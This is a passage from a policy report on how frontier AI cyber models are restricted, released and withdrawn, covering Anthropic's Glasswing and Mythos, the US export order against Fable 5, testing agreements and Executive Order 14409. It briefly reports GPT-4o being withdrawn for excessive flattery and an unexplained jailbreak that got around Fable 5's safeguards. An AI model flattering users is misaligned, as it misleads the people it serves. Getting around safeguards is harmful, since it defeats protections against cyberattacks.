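Anthropic reported in an update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which handles much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser after testing it with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. Mozilla's comparison is the closest thing to a test of what the restricted model added, but the two versions of Firefox differed and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

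Repairs went much more slowly, at least in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and published the numbers at each step:

| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Found to be real flaws | 1,587 |
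| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

Maintainers had repaired only 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. False alarms were not the main problem, since nine in ten of the checked flaws were real. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, included less serious flaws in its count and found that 97 of 1,596 reported flaws (6%) had been repaired.

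Anthropic gave three explanations. Many of the reports were recent, and maintainers conventionally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Some maintainers had probably made repairs without announcing them. But there was also a shortage of people to make repairs, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average.

Companies fixed flaws in their own code faster than volunteers did. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic security tool used Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. The comparison is loose because Anthropic did not say how severe those flaws were, but it suggests that a company with engineers and a weaker model can fix more flaws than volunteers who receive reports from a stronger model.

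Anthropic has since put more effort into repair. In August it set up a $35 million fund of free model use for open-source developers and for securing critical infrastructure, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). In October Anthropic (2026) introduced free scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks. It also conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Six months of restricted access had helped defenders much more with finding flaws than with fixing them.

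### Staged release and withdrawal

In a staged release, a developer widens access step by step and checks for misuse at each step. Anthropic released Mythos to about 50 organisations in April and about 200 in June. In August it let more defenders use the model through security companies' products. In October it opened applications to any security professional who could pass its checks, and moved Glasswing members into the Specialized tier. Staging meant Anthropic did not have to choose between limiting Mythos to 50 organisations and releasing it to everyone. The drawback is that defenders admitted late may still be waiting when criminals get an equally capable model elsewhere.

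If something goes wrong after release, a developer can withdraw the service from one customer or from all. Anthropic's verification rules allow it to narrow or remove a customer's access. If an organisation using the developer console exceeds its limit on users in the two higher tiers, it loses the programme's privileges until it is back within the limit. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days of release because the model had become excessively flattering.

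Withdrawing a model stops new misuse but leaves attackers with any exploits they have already written. It also harms customers more than a refusal at the start would have, because they may have built products or defences around the model. Anthropic apologised to customers in June 2026 when a US export-control directive led it to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A company that often withdraws models will find it hard to sell them to hospitals or banks, so developers have a commercial reason to wait for strong evidence before withdrawing one.

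### Withholding a model

The strictest measure is to withhold a finished model. Anthropic came close with Mythos Preview, which it said it did not plan to make generally available. It published a 244-page model card describing the model's abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a DeepLearning.AI article, noted that the company had never before published a model card without selling the model.

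Withholding a model from everyone outside the company would prevent outsiders from misusing it unless they stole it, but the public would depend on the company's own account of what the model can do. Anthropic has sometimes restricted its own staff's use too. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on an unnamed frontier model whose internal use the company limited while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

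### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei described several restrictions, which news reports partly conflated. The one that bears most directly on misuse was a pause in the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's misuse classifiers improved. Anthropic had found that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" it thought more capable models needed. Customers go without newer models during the pause, and Anthropic, which benefits from a release, also sets the standard and judges whether the classifiers meet it.

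The six-week delay to pretraining, from November to January, was meant to allow better protection of the weights against theft and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model follows its users' intentions and human values. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it could be extended if progress by January was unsatisfactory. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project's estimate of the effect on dangerous capabilities is much smaller, but the two views are compatible because a six-week delay can take away much of one company's lead and still hardly slow the field.

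As a third restriction, Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model in research on making models more capable. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, compared this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants for the whole industry. Two weeks allows some extra testing but leaves little time to fix any serious problem found.

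The transfer of staff may matter more than any of the delays, because delays help only if people use the time. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Better filters would let the company end the pause in general release. It had also given outside evaluators, including the testing group METR and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, access to its models similar to that of employees.

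### Competitive pressure

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities, committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. Anthropic then dropped its commitment to a unilateral pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors continued. In November a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, cited that decision as one reason for declaring that Anthropic was not a safe AI company.

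Kaplan's argument has some force, since a developer that withholds a hacking tool while a rival sells an equally capable one loses money and influence and protects nobody. But the argument is weakest when the developer is in the lead, because attackers cannot yet get around its restrictions by using a rival's model. Anthropic was in that position with Mythos Preview in April. In June it expected that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months and that some might release them without safeguards. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, a rough equal of Mythos 5, appeared after five months, so self-restraint by one company worked for roughly that long.

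Restraint may not be as expensive as companies fear. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the November announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that investors expected the measures to hurt the company badly. They may have thought that tighter security would protect its products, or that a six-week delay was too short to matter.

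Amodei's broader reply, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is that good practice spreads, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take an interest in the practice. He thinks the effect is stronger if Anthropic leads the industry, although he admits that leading also accelerates the field. He rejects a complete halt to AI development because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because the world would lose its benefits.

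Some evidence supports his theory. After Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, the White House's accord with leading developers called for the others to take similar steps, though the pressure on them then came partly from a government. OpenAI's trusted-access programme is poor evidence for the theory because it opened two months before Glasswing.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the recruitment effect exists but thinks Anthropic's overall bargain is bad. He argues that by staying at the front, the company pushes its rivals to hurry towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, which he considers badly inadequate even at their best. He also points out that a company in second place can still set an example, which Amodei concedes. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company,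 and sometimes doesn't. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on voluntary restraint, because outsiders can't know in advance what the company will do.

Developers could reduce the competitive disadvantage of pausing by doing it together. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a scheme in which a developer pauses certain work whenever a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too. They resume only after they have analysed the capability and put precautions in place. But each company must trust the others to report their failures and honour the pause, and a company that cheats gains the most. An agreement among competitors to hold back products could also breach competition law.

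Anthropic does not claim that voluntary measures are enough. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei warned that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic asks for a government power to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, but warns against overly broad regulation. The request could be right even though it serves Anthropic's commercial interest by binding its rivals as well.

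### Who is left out

When a company restricts a model, it also decides who benefits. Glasswing had about 200 partners after its June expansion. When Anthropic announced the expansion, it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. At most about one in 500 of them had access as partners.

Small security firms have reason to object, because two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and early use of Mythos gave them an advantage that a smaller competitor could not buy. Amazon and Google, also launch partners, are investors in Anthropic. Many people depend on software that these companies run, and any sensible list of defenders would probably include them. But the public had no say in the list, and an excluded firm could not tell whether Anthropic had considered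 its own commercial interests when choosing partners.

The October programme helps many of those Glasswing left out. Independent researchers can now apply for the Defense tier with an ordinary paid subscription. They still cannot get permission to write exploits, which researchers often use to convince sceptical companies that a flaw is real. A new testing firm may have to wait until it is a year old. Firms that want to use the models for clients need separate approval for each service.

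Access for foreign governments and companies can depend on Washington as well as on Anthropic. US officials take part in reviews for the Specialized tier, so a European grid operator that wants to test its most critical systems needs to satisfy them too. After the June suspension, Anthropic began by restoring Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) called the growing connection between frontier developers, geopolitical competition and American security agencies potentially troublesome. To other countries, an American company's restraint may look much like an American export restriction, and a Chinese open-weight model becomes more attractive.

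Anthropic responds that the restrictions are temporary and that it is widening access as fast as it safely can. It has given away model use, scanned open-source code for people who could not do so themselves, and said it plans to admit more organisations abroad. In April it also suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might be the best place for large security projects of this kind in the medium term. Under the October rules, Anthropic can still withdraw a customer's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

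## Can existing export-control law be used to withdraw a model?

In June 2026 the US government forced two frontier models off the market by telling Anthropic that it needed an export licence to offer them to foreigners. This was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The order lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful.

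### From launch to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strict filters against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Project Glasswing partners. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AISI and several private groups had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. Anthropic warned at the launch that it probably could not make any model immune to every jailbreak.

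Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that on 11 June, during a call about something else, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials, who sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. According to the same account, the administration told Anthropic the next day to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the Commerce Department set a deadline of 90 minutes.

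At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints Bloomberg's account. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered a Canadian on a work visa in Anthropic's offices as well as a customer in Toronto. Lutnick gave no reason for the order, and Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

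Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. By about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

### What changed before the order ended

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by that Sunday, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can currently build.

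On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. The list included more than 100 US companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

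On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Reuters saw the letter, and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists what Anthropic had promised in return: to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

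The main technical change was a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks the technique Amazon reported in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks more innocent requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Researchers at CAISI, the testing centre inside the Commerce Department, tried both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Only Anthropic has reported that opinion, but if the report is accurate, Commerce's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that Commerce had acted against. Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that it was unclear which changes or assurances had satisfied officials.

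### The powers behind the letter

American export controls cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Normally an exporter checks a public list to see whether its product needs a licence. Neither Fable 5 nor Mythos 5 was on the list. A rule from January 2025 would have added the weights of some models, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

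Commerce got around the missing entry by sending an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies a particular company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The letter takes effect immediately, without a published rule or public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly, mainly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. They suit an emergency because an official can write one in an afternoon, but Commerce doesn't have to make the letter or the evidence for it public.

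Commerce relied on the "deemed export" rule to cover foreigners inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign engineer in Texas, the law treats the release as an export to the engineer's home country.

An is-informed letter also needs a legal power behind it, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick cited two. The first, section 4817(b)(1), comes from the 2018 Act. It requires the commerce secretary to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security and allows interim controls, including by informing a single company that it needs a licence. However, the text in the U.S. Code applies these controls to technology that several agencies have already identified through a joint process, which must include a public comment period. Lutnick wrote three days after the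 models' release, too soon for anyone to have commented on them. Commerce could argue that an interim control is supposed to come before the full process, but the sentence that allows interim controls refers to technology "identified pursuant to" that process.

Four House members from both parties raised this problem on 18 June in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the required process and, if not, what allowed Commerce to skip it.

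The second power is a regulation, section 744.22(b), which lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence" user or use in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines such use fairly narrowly, as developing, operating, repairing or otherwise working on military items in support of an intelligence organisation of the armed forces. Officials review licence applications under this rule with a presumption of denial, so Anthropic had little to gain by applying.

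Commerce could have acted more openly. Mayer Brown suggests that it could publish a control in 0Y521, a holding category on the export list for sensitive items without a permanent entry. The control could set out which technical features bring a model under the rules, so that every developer could check its own models, which other developers could not do with a private letter to Anthropic.

### Whether using a model is an export

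Both powers depend on something being exported. When a person in Toronto types a question into Fable 5, the weights stay on a server and only an answer crosses the border. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that Commerce might be trying to control:

| Possible export | Whom a control would affect | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who handle them, and anyone sent a copy | Ordinary users never receive them |
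| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who obtain help with controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks | Lutnick's letter identified no such answers or items |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Commerce had long treated remote use of software as outside the rules |

The weights are the easiest thing to control under export law. But controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, and the company might need some of those employees to repair the safeguards.

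A model's dangerous answers could count as "technology", which the law defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. Instructions for operating a controlled hacking tool might qualify. But *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention individual answers. Mayer Brown adds that Commerce had never treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulation's definition of technology does include the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996.

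The Commerce Department's own advice is the biggest obstacle to controlling use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) advised a company that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to the export rules, and that the provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality. A 2011 opinion, summarised by the Export Compliance Training Institute, found that a provider does not export its customers' data to a foreign technician merely by letting the technician maintain the servers. The bureau's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concluded that a foreigner who runs a program on an American server has not received an export of software.

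These opinions leave Commerce some room to apply export controls. The 2014 opinion left open the possibility that technology might still be exported, and an AI model, unlike a rented spreadsheet program, can explain how to do things. Under the 2009 opinion, a provider also needs a licence if it knows its service will directly help someone make missiles in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. That exception could apply to a developer that knows a customer is building a biological weapon, but it does not justify cutting off every foreigner.

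Commerce could also point to distillation, since a foreign laboratory that collects enough of a model's answers can use them to train another model with some of the same abilities. The Harvard essay counters that engineers can sometimes recover a finished program's source code, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover finished programs. BIS has also written that merely potential access to technology is not a release of it.

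Congress seems to have shared these doubts about Commerce's authority. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. The bill was still pending in June. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Commerce lacked the power, although legislators sometimes pass a law only to settle a disagreement about existing law.

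### A country rule applied to the whole world

Section 744.22 names particular countries, but Lutnick's order covered every foreigner, including citizens of close allies. Commerce can partly defend this because the rule applies to Russian or Chinese military intelligence "wherever located", and an agent could open an account from Paris under a false name. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave Commerce some factual basis for fearing diversion to such agents, but knows of no precedent for using the rule against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. The other power offers Commerce little support, because section 4817 requires the secretary to consider restricted countries, likely uses and likely users when setting the level of control.

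There is also a free-speech problem. American sanctions law protects "informational materials", such as publications, from some government controls, and a model's answers may qualify. According to the Harvard essay, the export regulations have no such limit. But Section 4817 bars the secretary from using that section to control anything the protection covers, so the objection applies to one of the two powers Lutnick cited.

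Lawyers differed on how weak the government's legal position was. Rozenshtein called the authority "plausible", but he wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and had to guess which powers it cited. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground". Commerce's case was probably strongest for keeping the weights from foreign staff and weakest for a worldwide ban on ordinary use, which took the models down.

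### Legion LegalTech v. United States

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export and sanctions laws. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) considers the major questions doctrine the company's most important argument. Under that doctrine, the executive needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political weight. The Supreme Court relied on the doctrine in February when it struck down the administration's emergency tariffs.

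Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the company's law firm. The case therefore did not settle whether the order was legal. Commerce could still send a similar letter, and if it again lifted the order within three weeks, a court might again have no time to rule.

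### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public defence of the order. He said that the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that officials reluctantly imposed controls (Fortune, 2026). A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's "recklessness". A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything.

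Officials had other worries about Anthropic. It had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos, and later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, Amazon's finding was only part of the reason for the order, and a better classifier could not fully address the government's concerns.

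It is also unclear whether Commerce wanted to stop only foreigners from using the model. A reporter's post, copied on the website Backlist, describes Amodei telling Lutnick that the ban meant Anthropic could not keep the model available at all. Lutnick reportedly answered, "That's the point." This account is second-hand, but if it is accurate, Commerce used an export rule to withdraw a product from Americans.

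Anthropic's main objection was that cutting off Fable 5 took no new capability away from attackers, because in its tests weaker models already on the market could do what the bypass had unlocked. Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked the model's full hacking ability. Anthropic has published much more technical detail than the government, though it had an obvious interest in the result. It also argued that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every developer.

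Many people suspected that the government had singled Anthropic out. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The administration responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk, which it had never done to an American business before. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly welcomed the June order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking capabilities.

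Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and Amazon had raised the alarm. Two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which suggests that officials were not worried about Anthropic alone. But that was a request, whereas the order to Anthropic was backed by criminal penalties. The four House members asked whether Commerce had tested every model against the same standard. A published answer would have been better evidence than Sacks's denial of whether the dispute influenced the order.

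### Anthropic's call for a statutory power

In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block models, provided that a statute set out a fair and open process "grounded in technical facts". Earlier that month, Amodei had proposed tying such a power to outside assessments of risk, with protections against political favouritism. When the controls ended, Anthropic asked for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

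Rasser, who does not want Congress simply to adopt Anthropic's preferred policy, proposes an agency that would check urgent claims within 72 hours. The agency could then issue a temporary order, but it would have to produce a written finding within 30 days, and courts could review the result. A narrow jailbreak might lead only to a repair and closer monitoring.

That timetable would have allowed an order as long as the one in June, which ended before a written finding would have been due. But if the 72-hour check had confirmed Anthropic's account, the milder remedies could have let Fable 5 stay available while the company built the new classifier.

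### Eighteen days of restriction

The order did get results. Anthropic built the classifier within three weeks and promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Had this scale existed in June, the two sides could at least have argued about the same measurements. But Anthropic might have done some of this without an order, since it already had safeguards staff and had worked with government testers for nearly two years.

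The order took a tool away from defenders, and there is no public evidence that it prevented an attack. Approved American organisations went without Mythos 5 for two weeks, about a tenth of the five months before an open-weight model matched it. Many foreign Glasswing partners waited longer, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating to restore their access. They may have been able to use the older Mythos Preview in the meantime, because Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models.

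The harm to ordinary customers is harder to judge. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but it had been available for less than four days when the company switched it off. Even so, Legion called the model "integral to building and operating its platform" in its complaint, quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Other businesses had to find every internal tool that used Fable 5 and switch it to another model. A shutdown a year after launch would have done far more damage.

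The damage to trust may last longer. Semafor reported that European officials and other allies were frustrated at depending on Washington's decisions, and some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch". A hospital in Lyon, for example, now has to consider that a letter to a company in San Francisco could cut off its software overnight, for reasons that neither may be told. That gives the hospital a reason to choose an open-weight model, even one with weaker safeguards.

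## Can voluntary review before release stand in for a law?

Checking a model before release avoids much of the disruption that Fable 5's customers suffered, because nobody depends on the model yet. No federal statute requires such a check, so the US government has had to arrange reviews by agreement with developers.

### Testing agreements in the United States and Britain

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American testing agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

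Under these agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Testers can then see what the model itself can do, which is also what an attacker could get from it with a good jailbreak. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can be done in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

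Under the agreements, the government learns what a model can do but has no say over its release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, noted that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI is also not a purely neutral inspector, because its duties, listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page under the centre's new name, include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

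Britain's AISI also tests models before release with the developers' consent, and it has no statutory power to demand access. It publishes more of its findings than CAISI does, including the measurements of open-weight models described earlier. But the most capable Western models come from American companies, and Britain has no power comparable to the export controls that Commerce used in June. AISI could therefore do little more than object if a developer refused.

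Britain's access to unreleased models may also come to depend on the US government. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that in April 2026 OpenAI began briefing the Five Eyes governments (the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) so that they could be vetted for access to its cyber model. The company was then dealing with those governments directly, but it is unclear whether the US review framework that followed lets developers share unreleased models with foreign governments.

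Fable 5 showed the main weakness of testing without rules for acting on the results. Government testers from both countries attacked its safeguards before launch, but the Commerce Department still forced it off the market three days after launch. As far as is publicly known, officials and Anthropic had not agreed on what test result would justify withholding the model.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

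President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, a week before Fable 5 came out. The text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a review. Section 3 sets out these steps:

1. **Benchmark.** The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities.
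2. **Designation.** The NSA's director, after consulting other security and technology officials, determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model still under development meets it.
3. **Government access.** The developer can give the government the model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
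4. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together select the organisations that get early access, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

The order's four steps do not include public release, and many reports have got the timing wrong as a result. The review of up to 30 days comes before release to "other trusted partners", as the Congressional Research Service correctly explained, but AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) described it as coming before public release. The public waits for the review and then for however long the partners have the model to themselves. If a company used all 30 days and then gave partners 13 days, as happened with GPT-5.6, the public would wait 43 days. The order puts no limit on the partner stage, so the wait could be much longer.

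The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping people make a pathogen would not qualify under the order. CAISI does test for biological and chemical risks, but its agreements don't include a stage when only trusted partners can use the model.

Section 3 ends by saying that nothing in it "shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. A White House official later described this as a bar on any mandatory federal licensing, but the wording is narrower. It stops officials from citing Section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but it doesn't stop Commerce from using its powers under other laws, which Section 5 expressly preserves. The export-control letter that Anthropic received ten days later therefore didn't conflict with the order's text, although it went against the order's spirit.

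The president probably gave up little by including the clause. Just Security argued that he could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute authorizing it, and the order cites none. A developer also could not enforce the clause in court, because the order creates no rights against the government.

### GPT-5.6 and the first approved customers

On 16 June the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, suggested the ban on Fable 5 might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI in practice. Nine days later, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. The agencies had not finished designing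 the review the order called for.

Axios' source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) partly supports the comparison. Sol, the strongest of three versions, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws. It also found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI judged that Sol was below "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety policy.

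The preview began on 26 June with roughly 20 customers. OpenAI said only that it had told the government about its partners' participation, while AsiaOne described the customers as approved by the administration. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed to support AsiaOne's account. teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6 as US seeks early access* reports that he called extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" but disliked "the government picking the customers". Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has co-written a bill on frontier AI, objected that appointees were deciding company by company who got the newest model.

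OpenAI said it had agreed because this was the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. It also said the process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others.

While the preview ran, CAISI did more testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The public release came on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", and Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reported that OpenAI had said so too. The changes mentioned in Fortune's headline suggest that the talks affected the product as well as its release date.

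The preview was too short to give defenders much of a head start. In the earlier illustration, where the share of exposed systems halves every 30 days, 74% would still be exposed after 13 days, and that assumes far more than 20 organisations are making repairs. The preview was more useful as a trial of the safeguards. OpenAI wanted to find out whether its filters stopped misuse and still let legitimate users do their work.

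### Gold Eagle

On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, according to *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse* (Charfoos, Reed and colleagues, 2026). A different part of the same executive order had called for it. Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws from many industries, coordinates scanning so that companies don't all scan the same code, and prioritizes repairs.

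The programme is aimed at the slow repairs that held back Project Glasswing. With enough money and staff, it could do more for security than briefly delaying a model's release. The White House (2026) said that the programme used existing resources, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for it for 2027.

The official announcement doesn't mention approving anyone's access to AI models. But according to The Next Web's summary of a CNBC report from the same week, two people familiar with the matter said the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak would now need explicit government approval. By this account, Gold Eagle would let the White House decide which companies could use new models. A White House official responded that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take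 part voluntarily.

Both statements could be true, because the official denied approving releases, while CNBC's sources described approving customers. Anthropic's later rules partly support the sources, since US officials take part in reviews for the Specialized tier, which includes the Glasswing members. The published rules give officials no such role in the two lower tiers. At Anthropic, at least, the government appears to have a say over the most sensitive uses of a model but not over every customer.

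### What the August framework reportedly contains

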